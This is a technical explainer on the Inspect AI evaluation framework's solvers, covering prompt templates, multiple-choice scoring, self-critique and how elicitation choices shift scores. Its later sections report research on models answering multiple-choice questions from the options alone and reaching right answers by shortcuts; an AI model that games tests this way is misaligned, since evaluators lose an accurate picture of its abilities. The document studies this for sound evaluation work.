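# Inspect's built-in solvers: the prompting and tool-use steps of an AI evaluation

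## How Inspect runs a plan of solvers

Inspect is an open-source Python framework for evaluating large language models. It puts test questions to a model, collects the answers and scores them. Inspect was built by the UK government's AI Safety Institute, which became the AI Security Institute (AISI) on 14 February 2025, according to a note to the UK AI Security Institute's *Our fourth progress report* (2024). The earliest entry in the UK AI Security Institute's *Changelog* (2026) dates from 21 April 2024, and the public launch followed on 10 May. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, hoped at the time that other safety institutes, research organisations and academics would build on Inspect, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* (2024). AISI now develops Inspect with a company, Meridian Labs. The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect*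 documentation includes more than 200 ready-made evaluations.

A model's test score depends partly on how the evaluator words the question, and on whether they ask for written reasoning, supply a calculator or a search engine, and allow a second try. Researchers call these choices elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, settings and effort used to draw out what a model can do. In Inspect, most of these choices are made in components that AISI calls solvers.

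### Tasks, samples and the TaskState

An Inspect evaluation is a task, which bundles a dataset, a solver and a scorer. The dataset is a collection of samples, each of which is one test item. A sample's only required field is the input, the text that goes to the model. Most samples also have a target, which holds either the right answer or guidance for grading. Some have a list of answer choices, or metadata such as a topic label. The scorer grades the model's final output by comparing it with the target. The solver handles everything between the input and the final output. Usually several solvers run in sequence to do this, and that sequence is called the plan.

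Inspect gives every sample a record, the TaskState, which passes from one solver to the next. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Solvers* page, it consists mainly of `messages` (the conversation so far) and `output` (the model's latest answer). Each message has a role. A system message carries general instructions, a user message carries the question, an assistant message carries the model's reply, and a tool message carries the result of a function the model called. The TaskState also holds the available tools, the sample's metadata and a flag, `completed`. The sample's original input stays in a separate field so that solvers can still read it, because an earlier solver may have rewritten the question.

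A solver is then a function with two arguments. The state of a sample goes in, along with a function for calling the model, and the changed state comes out. The smallest useful solver has a one-line body:

```python
async def solve(state, generate):
    return await generate(state)
```

This is the built-in solver `generate()`, without its type annotations. The function that Inspect passes in is also called `generate`. It sends the conversation to the model, appends the reply to `messages` as an assistant message and stores it in `output`. A solver can call this function repeatedly for a longer exchange, or not at all if it only edits the prompt. `async` lets Inspect work on other samples while one of them waits for the model.

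Built-in solvers appear with parentheses in a task definition, as in `chain_of_thought()`, because each is a function that builds a solver. The function's arguments customise the solver, for example by supplying a different template (prompt text with named placeholders that Inspect fills in for each sample).

### Running the list

The simplest way to write a plan is as a Python list in the task's `solver` argument. Inspect runs the solvers in order, passing each one the state that the previous one returned. More often, authors wrap the sequence in a function, which can use `chain()` to join the steps into a single solver. They can then name that solver, give it parameters and reuse it in another task.

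The order of solvers matters. A solver that adds an instruction to the question has to come before `generate()`. If it came after, it would edit a question the model had already answered, and the output would not change.

A run can also stop before the end of the list. Any solver can set `completed` to true, and `chain()` then skips the remaining solvers, as the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect_ai.solver* reference specifies. A solver might do this when the first answer is already good enough not to need revision. The person running the evaluation can also stop runs early by limiting each sample's messages, tokens, time or cost in dollars. Since version 0.3.277, from October 2026, Inspect doesn't send a model call if the sample has already used up its token or cost limit. Early stops affect what there is to grade, because `output` still holds the first draft if a plan ends after its first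 model call.

If a task specifies no solver, Inspect uses `generate()`, which has the model answer the bare input. This is a useful baseline because every other plan adds something to it.

Older Inspect code uses `plan=` where current code uses `solver=`. The July 2024 version of the UK AI Security Institute's *Solvers* page still used the old name, and credited OpenAI Evals, OpenAI's evaluation framework, with the original idea of solvers and task states. A `Plan` object could also hold a `finish` solver that ran even after an early stop, and a `cleanup` function for releasing resources such as containers. On 16 September 2024 AISI added a command-line option, `--plan`, for replacing a task's plan. Eight days later it deprecated `Plan` in favour of solvers joined by `chain()`. The cleanup function is now a task option, but the current list of task options has no `finish`. The new arrangement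 is simpler because the whole sequence of solvers, which is still convenient to call a plan, now has the same type as any one of its steps.

### A worked example: the theory-of-mind task

For a long time the first example that newcomers met was a small test of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe. An earlier version of the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* home page presents it as a variant of the Sally-Anne test, in which somebody moves an object while another person is out of the room. In one sample, Hannah and Noah are on a patio where a sweater lies in a bucket. Noah leaves, Hannah moves the sweater to the pantry, and the question is where Hannah will look for it. The target is "pantry". (Hannah moved it herself, so this particular item involves no false belief.)

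The plan has three steps:

```python
solver=[chain_of_thought(), generate(), self_critique()]
```

The scorer is `model_graded_fact()`, which uses a model to judge whether the output contains the fact in the target. The count below is for a model with no tools, so each use of `generate` is one model call.

| Step | What happens | Messages | Model calls so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Inspect turns the input into a user message | 1 | 0 |
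| `chain_of_thought()` | Rewrites that message to ask for step-by-step reasoning | 1 | 0 |
| `generate()` | Calls the model and appends its answer | 2 | 1 |
| `self_critique()` | Gets a critique, appends it in a user message, then appends a revised answer | 4 | 3 |
| `model_graded_fact()` | Grades the revised answer | 4 | 4 |

So the sample ends with four messages after three calls, and grading adds a fourth call. `self_critique()` requests the critique in a separate call outside the conversation, and that call appends no message. The solver then adds the critique to the conversation as part of a new user message, and the model under test replies to it. Counting assistant messages in the finished conversation would therefore give two calls, although the plan made three.

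This count is based on source code printed in the UK AI Security Institute's documentation, and that code is somewhat out of date. It doesn't include two changes listed in the institute's changelog, an April 2024 change to the answer format in the default self-critique template and an October 2024 change to when the solver looks up its critique model. But neither change adds or removes a message or a call, and the current reference still has one template for requesting the critique and another for giving it back to the model.

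The number of messages and model calls depends on the solvers and the scorer. The July 2024 documentation put `system_message()` at the front of the list, which makes five messages with the same number of calls. Having several graders vote on each answer would add grading calls. With a single grader, this plan takes 4,000 calls for 1,000 samples. A lone `generate()` with the same scorer would take 2,000, so comparing the two plans also means comparing different numbers of calls.

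The theory-of-mind example is no longer on AISI's home page, but a slightly different version still appears on the page about solvers. The home page now opens with SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions whose plan consists only of `generate()`, and a security exercise that an agent works through using tools.

### Logging and swapping

Because every solver takes and returns the same kind of state, solvers by different people can go in one list without adapter code. The `@solver` decorator above a solver's function registers it with Inspect so that the log can capture its name and arguments, and `chain()` adds an entry to the sample's transcript for every step it runs. Someone reading the log can see, for example, that a score came from `chain_of_thought()` with a custom template. They can also rerun the evaluation by using `inspect log export-config` to turn the log into a configuration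 file that covers the task, model, solver and generation settings.

The greater benefit is that a tester can change the plan and leave the rest of the task alone. The UK AI Security Institute's *Tasks* page demonstrates this with a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to find a hidden string on a computer system. The default plan gives the model two tools and lets it use them in a simple loop. An alternative, `ctf_agent`, runs the model as an agent that may submit up to three answers. One option on the command line switches between them:

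```
inspect eval ctf.py --solver=ctf_agent
```

Adding `-S attempts=5` raises the number of tries. The challenges and the scorer stay the same, so if the model and its settings are also unchanged, any difference in results beyond chance variation comes from the elicitation. Python users can make the same swap through `eval()`, or through `task_with()`, which adapts a task from somebody else's package. For Inspect Evals, the collection of ready-made benchmarks, the UK AI Security Institute's *Configurability Standard for inspect_evals tasks* asks contributors to supply a default solver, a default scorer and documented examples of overriding settings at run time.

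Scorers are harder to replace. `task_with()` can do it, but the command that runs an evaluation has no general option for it, so a task's author has to add one. This seems a sensible default, because a tester who changed the plan and the scorer together would struggle to tell which had changed the score.

### Where the scorer depends on the plan

Swapping solvers under a fixed scorer only works if the scorer can read the new plan's output, and often it can't. Many scorers look for the answer in a particular place or format, which the model uses because a solver's prompt specifies it.

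The UK AI Security Institute's tutorial includes a task built on a dataset of mathematics problems. Its plan uses `prompt_template()` to request a last line that begins with "ANSWER:", and then calls the model. The scorer searches the output for that line. If it finds one, it uses a model to check whether the expression there is equivalent to the target. If it finds none, it immediately marks the sample incorrect. If a tester replaced the plan with a bare `generate()`, a model that solved the problem and finished with "so x is 12" would score zero. The drop in scores would look like a collapse in mathematical ability, even though the tester had removed only one sentence of the prompt.

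Inspect's built-in `answer()` scorer works on the same principle. When the expected text is missing, it returns "incorrect", which counts as 0.0 in the average, and adds the reason code `invalid_response_format`. A tester who sees this code on a third of the samples knows to read some transcripts before drawing conclusions about the model.

Models differ in how often they miss the format, so the problem can distort comparisons between models as well as between plans. Until August 2024, a multiple-choice reply with no readable answer caused an error in Inspect. When the UK AI Security Institute changed Inspect to score these replies as incorrect, it noted in the changelog that Llama 3 and 3.1, two generations of Meta's open-weight models, produced them especially often. One can defend the penalty on the grounds that following instructions is part of being capable, but only if the new plan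 gave the instruction.

A model-graded scorer depends less on the answer's format, because a grader can find "pantry" in a paragraph of reasoning. That is roughly why the theory-of-mind task uses one. However, it requires an extra model call per sample, and the grader, which by default is the model being tested, can also make mistakes.

Inspect's code also doesn't fully separate solvers from datasets and scorers. The TaskState carries the sample's target, so a solver can read the right answer. A solver can also run the scorer partway through and use the result to decide whether to continue, or write its own scores. AISI offers these features for evaluations in which solving and scoring are hard to separate. Whoever writes the solver is responsible for keeping the right answer out of the plan.

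The task option `setup` partly prevents format problems when a plan is replaced. Solvers in `setup` run before the main plan, even if someone substitutes a different one. An author who puts the "ANSWER:" instruction there can be fairly confident that it will reach the model, unless the new plan rewrites it or asks for a different format. If format problems have already affected logged results, the command `inspect score` can apply another scorer to the saved outputs without rerunning the solvers.

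## Solvers that rewrite the prompt: system_message(), prompt_template() and chain_of_thought()

Most plans start by editing the prompt before the first model call. One solver may add general instructions, and another may wrap the question in a request for a certain kind of answer. The built-in solvers that do most of this editing are `system_message()`, `prompt_template()` and `chain_of_thought()`. None of them calls the model, although a longer prompt uses more tokens.

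### What each solver changes

The table follows the current reference documentation from the UK AI Security Institute.

| Solver | What it does | Where the text lands | What can fill the placeholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| `system_message()` | Inserts a new system message | After any existing system messages, or at the top if there are none | Sample metadata, the store, named parameters |
| `prompt_template()` | Rewrites the user message | In the same message | `{prompt}`, sample metadata, the store, named parameters |
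| `chain_of_thought()` | Rewrites the user message | In the same message | `{prompt}` only |

`system_message()` never overwrites anything, so a plan that uses it twice sends the model two system messages, in the order of the plan.

The other two solvers edit the message that holds the question, which the UK AI Security Institute's February 2026 page on solvers defines as the first user message in the conversation. If a plan has since added another user message, `prompt_template()` leaves it unchanged. If there is no user message, Inspect raises an error.

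Each solver edits the text that the previous one produced. If `chain_of_thought()` runs after `prompt_template()`, its template wraps the output of `prompt_template()`. This makes it easy to repeat an instruction or to give two that conflict.

### How Inspect fills in a template

Each placeholder in a template is a name in curly braces. `{prompt}` stands for the current text of the user message. Other names can come from the sample's metadata, from the store (shared values that solvers can read and write while a sample runs), or from parameters that the evaluator passes by name. For example:

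```python
solver=[
    system_message("The next question is about {topic}."),
    prompt_template("{prompt}\n\nGive temperatures in {unit}.",
                    unit="kelvin"),
    chain_of_thought(),
    generate(),
]
```

If a sample asks when water boils and its metadata gives the topic as chemistry, the system message will mention chemistry. The user message will contain the question and the sentence about kelvin, both wrapped in the default chain-of-thought text. The topic can vary between samples, but the unit stays the same for the whole run. If a metadata field and a named parameter share a name, `prompt_template()` uses the parameter's value, at least in the source code that the UK AI Security Institute published in February 2026.

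The same code accepts a file or a web address in place of the template text, which lets users store long prompts outside the task's code.

### The final answer line

The default template of `chain_of_thought()` prompts the model to reason step by step and then give its final answer on a line by itself, so that the scorer can ignore the reasoning. A scorer that searched the whole response for the target might give credit for a matching intermediate result even when the final answer was wrong.

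Adding `chain_of_thought()` to a plan changes both the reasoning and the answer format, so a tester who compares it with a bare `generate()` can't separate the two effects. A fairer baseline would use `prompt_template()` to request the same final line without mentioning reasoning.

### A worked example: GSM8K

In August 2025, the UK AI Security Institute's tutorial still included a task that combined `system_message()` and `prompt_template()`. The task used GSM8K, a dataset of about 8,500 grade-school maths word problems that take several steps to solve. The current tutorial no longer includes it, but Inspect Evals has a packaged version, *GSM8K*.

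Each record in the dataset has a question and a worked solution, which ends with `####` and the final number. The tutorial's code splits the solution at `####`, uses the number as the sample's target, and stores the working in the sample's metadata as `reasoning`.

The code then picks ten records from the training part of the dataset, using a fixed random seed. It writes out each one as a question, the heading "Reasoning:", the working, and a line with "ANSWER:" and the number. `system_message()` puts all ten in a single system message, so every test question comes with the same ten solved examples, a technique called few-shot prompting. The test questions come from a separate part of the dataset. Setting `fewshot=0` removes the examples and leaves the rest of the plan unchanged.

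Next, `prompt_template()` wraps the question. This is the user message for one of the problems, with the parts in square brackets condensed:

```
Solve the following math problem step by step.
[The last line should have the form "ANSWER: $ANSWER".]

Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day. [She eats three, uses four for
muffins and sells the others at $2 each.] How much in dollars does
she make every day at the farmers' market?

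[A reminder about the answer line, which needs no \boxed command.]

Reasoning:
```

Inspect fills in only placeholders in curly braces, so the model receives `$ANSWER` as written and should replace it with its own answer. `\boxed` is a LaTeX command that many maths datasets use to mark a final answer.

Janet has 16 − 3 − 4 = 9 eggs left to sell and makes $18, so a good reply works through the subtraction and ends with "ANSWER: 18". The scorer, `match(numeric=True)`, checks for the target number at the end of the output and ignores dollar signs, commas and full stops. It doesn't require the word "ANSWER", so a reply ending with "she makes $18." should also pass. The tutorial's other maths task is stricter, because its scorer rejects any reply without the answer line.

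Until 8 August 2026, a bug kept the scorer from reading numbers written with an escaped dollar sign, such as `\$18`, and it could match a different number in the output instead. On 30 August, the UK AI Security Institute also made the scorer accept numbers with attached punctuation, such as "42!" or "(42)". The same replies may therefore get slightly different GSM8K scores before and after that month.

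The task also shows a risk of filling templates from metadata. One function builds both the solved examples and the test samples, so each test sample carries its own worked solution in the `reasoning` field of its metadata. The prompt ends with the literal text "Reasoning:", and an evaluator who wrote `{reasoning}` there instead would show the model the solution.

### Where templates go wrong

A template's author has to double any curly braces that should appear as text, such as those in code or JSON. Python otherwise treats the `"answer"` in `{"answer": 4}` as a placeholder name, so the template needs `{{"answer": 4}}`.

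That is tedious when a system message contains long code samples. Dash Evals, a project that tests models on programming with Dart and Flutter, avoids it with its own solver, `add_system_message()`. According to the project's documentation, this solver inserts its text literally because the formatting step in `system_message()` would fail on braces in code examples. As a result, it can't fill in any values.

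Braces inside the question are harmless because Python doesn't parse the values it substitutes. But in the GSM8K task the ten examples are part of the template, so Python parses any braces in them. The code works because word problems rarely contain braces. For a dataset full of LaTeX fractions, it would be better to write `system_message("{examples}", examples=text)`, which passes the examples as a value.

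The UK AI Security Institute fixed three other problems in 2026:

- **File paths (28 July).** `chain_of_thought()` did not load a template when given a file path, although its documentation allowed one. It seems to have treated the path itself as the template. In that case the model would have received a file name in place of the question.
- **Extra placeholders (3 September).** A custom chain-of-thought template with any placeholder other than `{prompt}` used to stop with an error. Now unknown placeholders stay in the text unchanged, as they do in the other prompt solvers. JSON still needs doubled braces.
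- **Text and images (9 October).** When a user message contained both text and images, rewriting the text moved it after the images. Now it stays where the author put it. The change affects `prompt_template()`, `chain_of_thought()` and `multiple_choice()`, and the changelog warns that baselines may shift.

Since the September fix, a misspelled placeholder no longer stops the run, so the model may receive a thousand prompts containing the literal text "{topci}" before anybody notices. Reading one transcript before a long run would catch the error.

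Before the October fix, adding `chain_of_thought()` to a task that put text before an image also moved the question to after the image. A bare `generate()` doesn't rewrite the message, so it always kept the original order. In old comparisons of the two plans on such tasks, any difference in scores could have come from either the chain-of-thought prompt or the changed order.

### Does a request for reasoning still help?

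In 2022 language models did badly on problems like Janet's ducks, and making the models larger hadn't solved this. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that accuracy on GSM8K rose from 16% to 47% when researchers put examples with written-out reasoning in the prompt. Another group then found that the sentence "Let's think step by step" helped with many kinds of problem without any examples. Inspect offers both techniques, with worked examples in the GSM8K task and an instruction in `chain_of_thought()`.

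Those results explain why the solver exists, but they are a poor guide to its effect on current models. Developers now train models on large amounts of step-by-step reasoning, and *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) argues that the old prompts may interfere with reasoning patterns the models have already learned. In one of its examples, Mathstral, a model specialised in mathematics, receives only the problem statement and still writes a complete solution with the right answer. The paper accepts that general-purpose models often benefit from explicit guidance, but doubts that models specialised in reasoning do. It also notes that evaluators still use chain-of-thought prompts as standard when they test new releases.

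There is some evidence that chain-of-thought prompts can do harm. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025), a guide for life scientists, describes results on a range of cognitive psychology tasks in which these prompts consistently and significantly lowered the scores of reasoning models. Scores also fell for models without built-in reasoning, but by less. The account is second-hand and gives no effect sizes, so it is a better reason to check whether the prompt lowers scores than a basis for estimating by how much.

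The same guide recommends telling reasoning models to "think hard", which may look like the opposite advice. Its example is a request to count the references in a document. The model answered 77 after less than five seconds, then got the right number in a new conversation after thinking for about 400 seconds. But the model thought for longer the second time without being told to, so the example shows that thinking time matters and varies between runs, but is weak evidence that the words "think hard" help. An evaluator can often control thinking time more directly through the model's reasoning-effort setting.

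For a reasoning model, then, only the answer line in these templates is clearly still useful. The maths template in the UK AI Security Institute's current *Tutorial* still includes an instruction to write that line but, unlike the old GSM8K template, doesn't mention working step by step.

### Solved examples and changes of wording

Few-shot examples can also stop mattering. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) tested whether GPT-5 could predict which of two research ideas would do better. The paper tested the model with no examples and with three solved examples, one from each of three difficulty levels, at three reasoning-effort settings.

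| Reasoning effort | Accuracy with no examples | Accuracy with three examples |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 57.65% | 57.89% |
| Medium | 59.61% | 59.03% |
| High | 61.10% | 60.41% |

Adding the examples changed accuracy by at most 0.7 points, and lowered it at medium and high effort. Without examples, going from low to high effort added about 3.5 points. This doesn't settle what the examples in the GSM8K task do, because that task uses ten examples instead of three and tests school arithmetic, which is very different from forecasting research results. Its examples may still help a weaker model, or show any model the answer format.

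A small change in wording can have a larger effect. *More Reader Data or a Better Teacher?* (2026) compared models' rankings of the sentences on a page with what readers had highlighted. The standard prompt asked for the most important sentences first. Asking instead for the sentences a typical reader would highlight made the results worse, even though that wording sounds closer to what the study was measuring. GPT-6 Astra lost 0.041 in average precision (a ranking score between 0 and 1) and Claude Opus 5.5 lost 0.036, and both intervals excluded zero.

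Astra had come closest of the seven new models to a meaningful improvement on the study's reference, with a gain of 0.016. The reworded prompt lowered its score by more than twice that amount. This check is exploratory because the researchers added it after seeing the test results and ran it on the development data. An older model, GPT-5.4, had shown the same drop in earlier work, which makes a fluke less likely.

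### Expert personas in the system message

People often use `system_message()` to give the model a role, such as "you are an expert in chemistry". In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) tested twelve personas on six models, with each persona written at three lengths. Eight were experts in areas such as maths, coding and writing, and four were defined by their behaviour, such as a critic or a safety monitor.

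On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the models did best with no persona. Accuracy was 71.6% without one, 68.0% with the shortest version and 66.3% with the longest. The team suggests that a persona pushes the model towards following instructions and away from recalling facts, but the accuracy figures alone can't confirm this.

Results on open-ended tasks were mixed. On MT-Bench, where another model marks the answers out of ten, long expert personas raised scores in five of eight categories, including extraction (+0.65) and STEM (+0.60). Scores fell by 0.65 in coding, 0.20 in humanities and 0.10 in maths. For example, without a persona, Mistral-7B correctly gave the chance of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice as 35/36. With a maths expert persona, it added 3 and 6 to get nine outcomes and reached the wrong answer.

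Some of the gains may reflect presentation more than ability. Hu and colleagues point out that the STEM persona adds no knowledge but leads the model to structure its answer in a way the judging model prefers. An evaluator using a model-graded scorer could easily mistake the resulting higher score for greater scientific ability.

The largest effect was on safety. A long "Safety Monitor" persona raised the refusal rate on JailbreakBench, a set of attempts to get harmful answers out of a model, from 53.2% to 70.9%. The shortest version raised it by about half as much. A refusal rate measured under one system message is therefore weak evidence of the same model's rate under another.

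The results differed for two of the six models, which had been trained to reason using outputs from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. Almost any persona improved their reasoning, coding and STEM scores, whether or not it fitted the question. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the longer prompt. Putting the persona in the system message rather than the user message made a difference for some models but hardly any for others, including Qwen and Mixtral. So moving a persona from `system_message()` to `prompt_template()` may change a score, depending on the model.

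These models are all old by the standards of late 2026, and several are small, so the exact numbers probably won't carry over to current models. But the split between knowledge and style is still a good reason to consider what a system message is for. For example, the tutorial's security task tells the model that it is a computer security expert and should reply in a few words. The request for brevity makes replies easier to grade, but the persona may not help, or may reduce accuracy somewhat. Rerunning the task without the persona would show which.

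## Multiple-choice questions and self-critique: multiple_choice() and self_critique()

The prompt-editing solvers leave the model call to `generate()`, while `multiple_choice()` and `self_critique()` each fill in a template and then call the model themselves. This is convenient, but a single entry in the plan then also determines the answer format and what the model sees before it answers.

### From lettered choices to a score

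The UK AI Security Institute demonstrates `multiple_choice()` on MMLU. One of its questions asks for the degree of a field extension, Q(√2, √3, √18) over Q, and offers the answers 0, 4, 2 and 6. (√18 is 3√2, so it adds nothing new, and the degree is 4.) The sample has the question as its input, the four numbers as its choices and the letter B as its target. The choices are stored without letters because the solver adds them. The model then receives roughly this, with the parts in square brackets reworded:

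```
[Reply only with "ANSWER: $LETTER", where LETTER is one of A,B,C,D.]

[What is the degree of Q(√2, √3, √18) over Q?]

A) 0
B) 4
C) 2
D) 6
```

The solver calls the model and looks for a letter in the reply. The `choice()` scorer then compares that letter with the target. According to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.scorer*, this scorer assumes that the prompt labelled the options with letters in order, and it reports accuracy with a standard error. It is the only built-in scorer that works with `multiple_choice()`, so anyone who needs different parsing has to write their own.

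The task definition is short:

```python
Task(
    dataset=task_dataset,
    solver=multiple_choice(),
    scorer=choice(),
)
```

The plan needs no separate `generate()`, because the solver calls it internally. The documentation explains this but then says "so you do need to" include it separately, where a "not" seems to be missing. The example beside that sentence has no `generate()`, and the UK AI Security Institute's newer reference says there is no need for a second call. Following the sentence literally would add a model call to every sample.

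### Options, templates and shuffling

With `cot=True`, the prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning before the answer line. The default, `False`, restricts only the visible reply, so a reasoning model may still reason at length before it writes "ANSWER: B". The `max_tokens` argument limits the output length, and if the reply is cut off before its last line, there is no answer letter to read.

`multiple_correct=True` is for questions with more than one right answer. In the reference's example, the question is which numbers are squares and the choices are 3, 4 and 9, so the target is the list B and C. The model gets no credit unless it names both.

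A custom template must contain `{question}` and `{choices}`, and may contain `{letters}`, which lists the permitted letters. Supplying one disables both `cot` and `multiple_correct`. For example, `multiple_choice(template=my_text, cot=True)` prompts the model to reason only if `my_text` includes that instruction. Editing a built-in template, available through `MultipleChoiceTemplate`, is safer than writing one from scratch.

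Test authors may put the right answer in some positions more often than others, and models may favour certain positions too. Shuffling the choices helps with both problems. The documented way is to do it in the dataset, either while loading it or afterwards:

```python
dataset = dataset.shuffle_choices(seed=42)
```

When the options are shuffled, Inspect changes each target to match the new order, and the seed makes that order reproducible. The evaluator still has to look for options that refer to other options, such as "Both A and B" or "all of the above", because shuffling can turn them into nonsense.

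### When the parser misses a right answer

The model replies in free text, so code has to find the answer letter in it. The UK AI Security Institute fixed several faults in this step between August and October 2026.

| Date of fix | What caused trouble | Effect before the fix |
|---|---|---|
| 16 August | A comma before "and", as in `ANSWER: A, B, and C` | Inspect found no answer |
| 21 August | A stray comma after one letter, as in `ANSWER: A,` | Inspect found no answer |
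| 16 September | Letters in LaTeX or markdown, such as `$B$`, `**B**` or `(B)` | The sample counted as incorrect |
| 31 October | Blank choices in the dataset | Letters could shift, so the target no longer matched its option |

The September fix probably matters most, since many chat models tend to put their final answer in bold. Identical replies may therefore get different scores in July and October.

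Blank choices cause a different problem, because the fault is in the data. Suppose a dataset lists the choices red, green and blue, with a blank somewhere before green. Code that keeps the blank gives green the letter C, while code that drops it gives green the letter B. If the target was written for one lettering and the code uses the other, the model loses a mark for correctly choosing green. Inspect now rejects blank choices that shift the letters.

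If a model chooses the right option on 150 of 200 questions but writes 12 of those answers in a format the parser can't read, its accuracy is 75% but its reported score is 69% (138 out of 200). That six-point difference is larger than the amount by which the longest expert personas lowered the models' MMLU accuracy in the experiment by Hu and colleagues.

Since 16 September, `choice()` has recorded why it found no answer. An empty reply gets the reason `no_response`, and an unreadable one gets `invalid_response_format`. If the 12 replies in the example were the only unreadable ones, a tester could see from the log that the true accuracy lay between 69% and 75%, and could find the exact figure by reading those 12 transcripts. The same release made `choice()` raise an error when a sample has no answer options. Previously it marked such samples incorrect without warning, so a mistake in loading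 the dataset could make a model look very weak.

### How much the options help

Even when every answer is parsed correctly, a multiple-choice score can overstate how well a model would do without the options. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown compared 27 models on 15 benchmarks in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025). In one condition, the model saw the question and the options before it reasoned, as it does with `multiple_choice()`. In another, it saw only the question and had to produce its own answer. Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher with the options.

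That range can't apply to every large model. OpenAI's o3 got 77% without options, so it had at most 23 points to gain. Nearly all the reasoning models scored above 90% with options, which made them look more alike than they did without options.

Guessing explains part of any such gap, so the team subtracted it. Their measure of exploitation is

E = (A_MC − 1/k) − A_FT × (k − 1)/k

where A_MC is accuracy with options, A_FT is accuracy without them and k is the number of options. It is easier to read as a comparison with a model that answers what it knows and guesses the rest. Take invented scores of 60% without options and 90% with four options. Guessing on the remaining 40% of questions would add 10 points and bring the first score to 70%. E is the other 20 points.

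Nearly every model did better with options than this guessing adjustment would predict. One possible explanation is that a model works out an answer, finds that it isn't on the list and picks the nearest option. Raman and colleagues found this behaviour in only about 23% of the cases where a reasoning model was right with options and wrong without them. Models can also eliminate options or try each one in turn. Substituting four candidate values into an equation is often much easier than solving it.

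The team also hid the questions and showed only the options. Most models still scored above chance, and reasoning models scored 12.6 points higher than the others. When the team replaced one option in every question, sometimes the right one, with "No other option is correct", that lead shrank to 5.3 points. The reasoning models chose the new option 56% of the time, although it was right only 25% of the time. Their written reasoning often suggested that the question might be a trick.

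Harder wrong answers did not reliably stop models from working out the answer from the options alone. MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question where MMLU has four, was harder for most models to exploit this way, but they could usually still beat chance. Two Mistral models exploited it more than they did MMLU.

The direction of the 30 to 40 point gap is more certain than its size, some of which may come from grading error. When questions had no options, a program compared the model's answer with the known one, and it could mark a number wrong for having too many significant figures. The researchers reduced this problem by keeping only questions whose reference answers the program could grade, but it may still have marked some correct replies wrong. They also acknowledge evidence from other work that the multiple-choice format can lower scores.

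*Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* recommends letting the model reason about the question before showing it the options. An Inspect user would need a custom solver for this, because `multiple_choice()` puts the options in the first prompt. The approach would also work less well for reasoning models, which can start reasoning again once they see the options. The paper's 2026 conference summary adds that the wrong option a model picks is often a poor guide to the mistake it made.

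### Is it cheating to use the options?

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, are less worried about models answering correctly without seeing the question. They tested 12 models on 1,000 items from each of three benchmarks, with and without the question and with and without reasoning. Every model beat chance when given only the options, and GPT-5 reached 56% on ARC, a test of school science. But reasoning raised these options-only scores in just 15 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark. Making GPT-5 Mini reason for longer helped only slightly.

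The team then read 180 of the models' written explanations for ARC. Some relied on shallow cues, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. Others recalled facts, ruled out false statements or tried to reconstruct the missing question. When models tried this last strategy, the reconstructed question matched the real one in meaning 83% of the time if the answer was right and 9% of the time if it was wrong. The researchers can't rule out that some questions were in the models' training data, and a written explanation may not show how a model chose its answer. The explanations did pass three standard checks of whether they fit the models' answers.

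One item shows the shallow kind of success. It asks what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, one that gives off heat, and the options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without seeing the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the car engine because the other things belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, also a correct answer, the model chose the glass bottle.

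A high options-only score doesn't prove that a benchmark is broken, and reading the explanations can show which items need repair. This weakens the case for calling models "exploiters" more than it weakens the measurements. Reconstructing a question from four options is impressive, but a model answering an open question has no options to work from, so the gap that Raman and colleagues measured still matters for predicting performance on open questions.

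Removing the options doesn't guarantee sound reasoning either. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) examined science problems that models answered correctly by guessing, numerical search or other shortcuts, without a valid derivation. The rate of such answers was 2.2% on common problems, 28.3% at Olympiad level and 37.4% on HLE, a very difficult expert exam. Across frontier models, they made up between 8.2% and 44.1% of the answers credited as correct. Any scorer that checks only the final answer, including `choice()`, will mark them correct.

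### How self_critique() works

`self_critique()` needs an existing answer, so it comes after `generate()` in a plan. It then makes two more calls, as in the theory-of-mind example.

Suppose a sample asks how many minutes are in a week and the model answers 10,800. `self_critique()` puts the question and this draft into a critique template and sends the filled-in template to the critic, which is the same model by default. The critic might reply that seven days of 1,440 minutes make 10,080. The solver then adds a user message that contains the question, the draft and the critique, and asks for an improved answer. The model receives this message along with the earlier conversation, and the scorer grades its reply.

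In the code printed by the UK AI Security Institute, the critic receives only the sample's original input and the latest answer. It doesn't receive the system message, tool results or the instructions that `prompt_template()` added. If a system message specified replies of a few words, the critique might describe the answer as too short.

This problem is worst for multiple-choice questions. The sample stores the choices in a separate field from the input, so the critic would see the question about the field extension and the answer "ANSWER: B", but not what B stands for. To use both solvers together, an evaluator would have to copy the choices into the sample's metadata and write a critique template that includes them. They should also check that a revised letter reaches the scorer, because `multiple_choice()` reads the letter after its own model call, before `self_critique()` runs.

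The default critique template includes the instruction that a good answer "NEVER refuses to answer". This is harmless in a trivia test and may discourage evasive replies. A test of whether a model refuses dangerous requests needs a custom `critique_template`, because the default could push the model towards compliance, and the measured refusal rate would then partly reflect the template.

The second template instructs the model to repeat its original answer exactly if it was already correct. The printed version also requires the reply to have the exact form "Answer: <your answer>", so a model can't follow both instructions if its correct original answer included a paragraph of reasoning. The wording in an installed copy may differ, so it is worth checking against the scorer.

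A fixed answer format can also make it look as if the model corrected itself. If the scorer can't parse the answer in the draft but can parse it in the revision, the score rises even though the model didn't correct its answer. An evaluator can test for this with a `completion_template` that leaves out the critique and only asks the model to restate its answer in the required format.

### Choosing the critic

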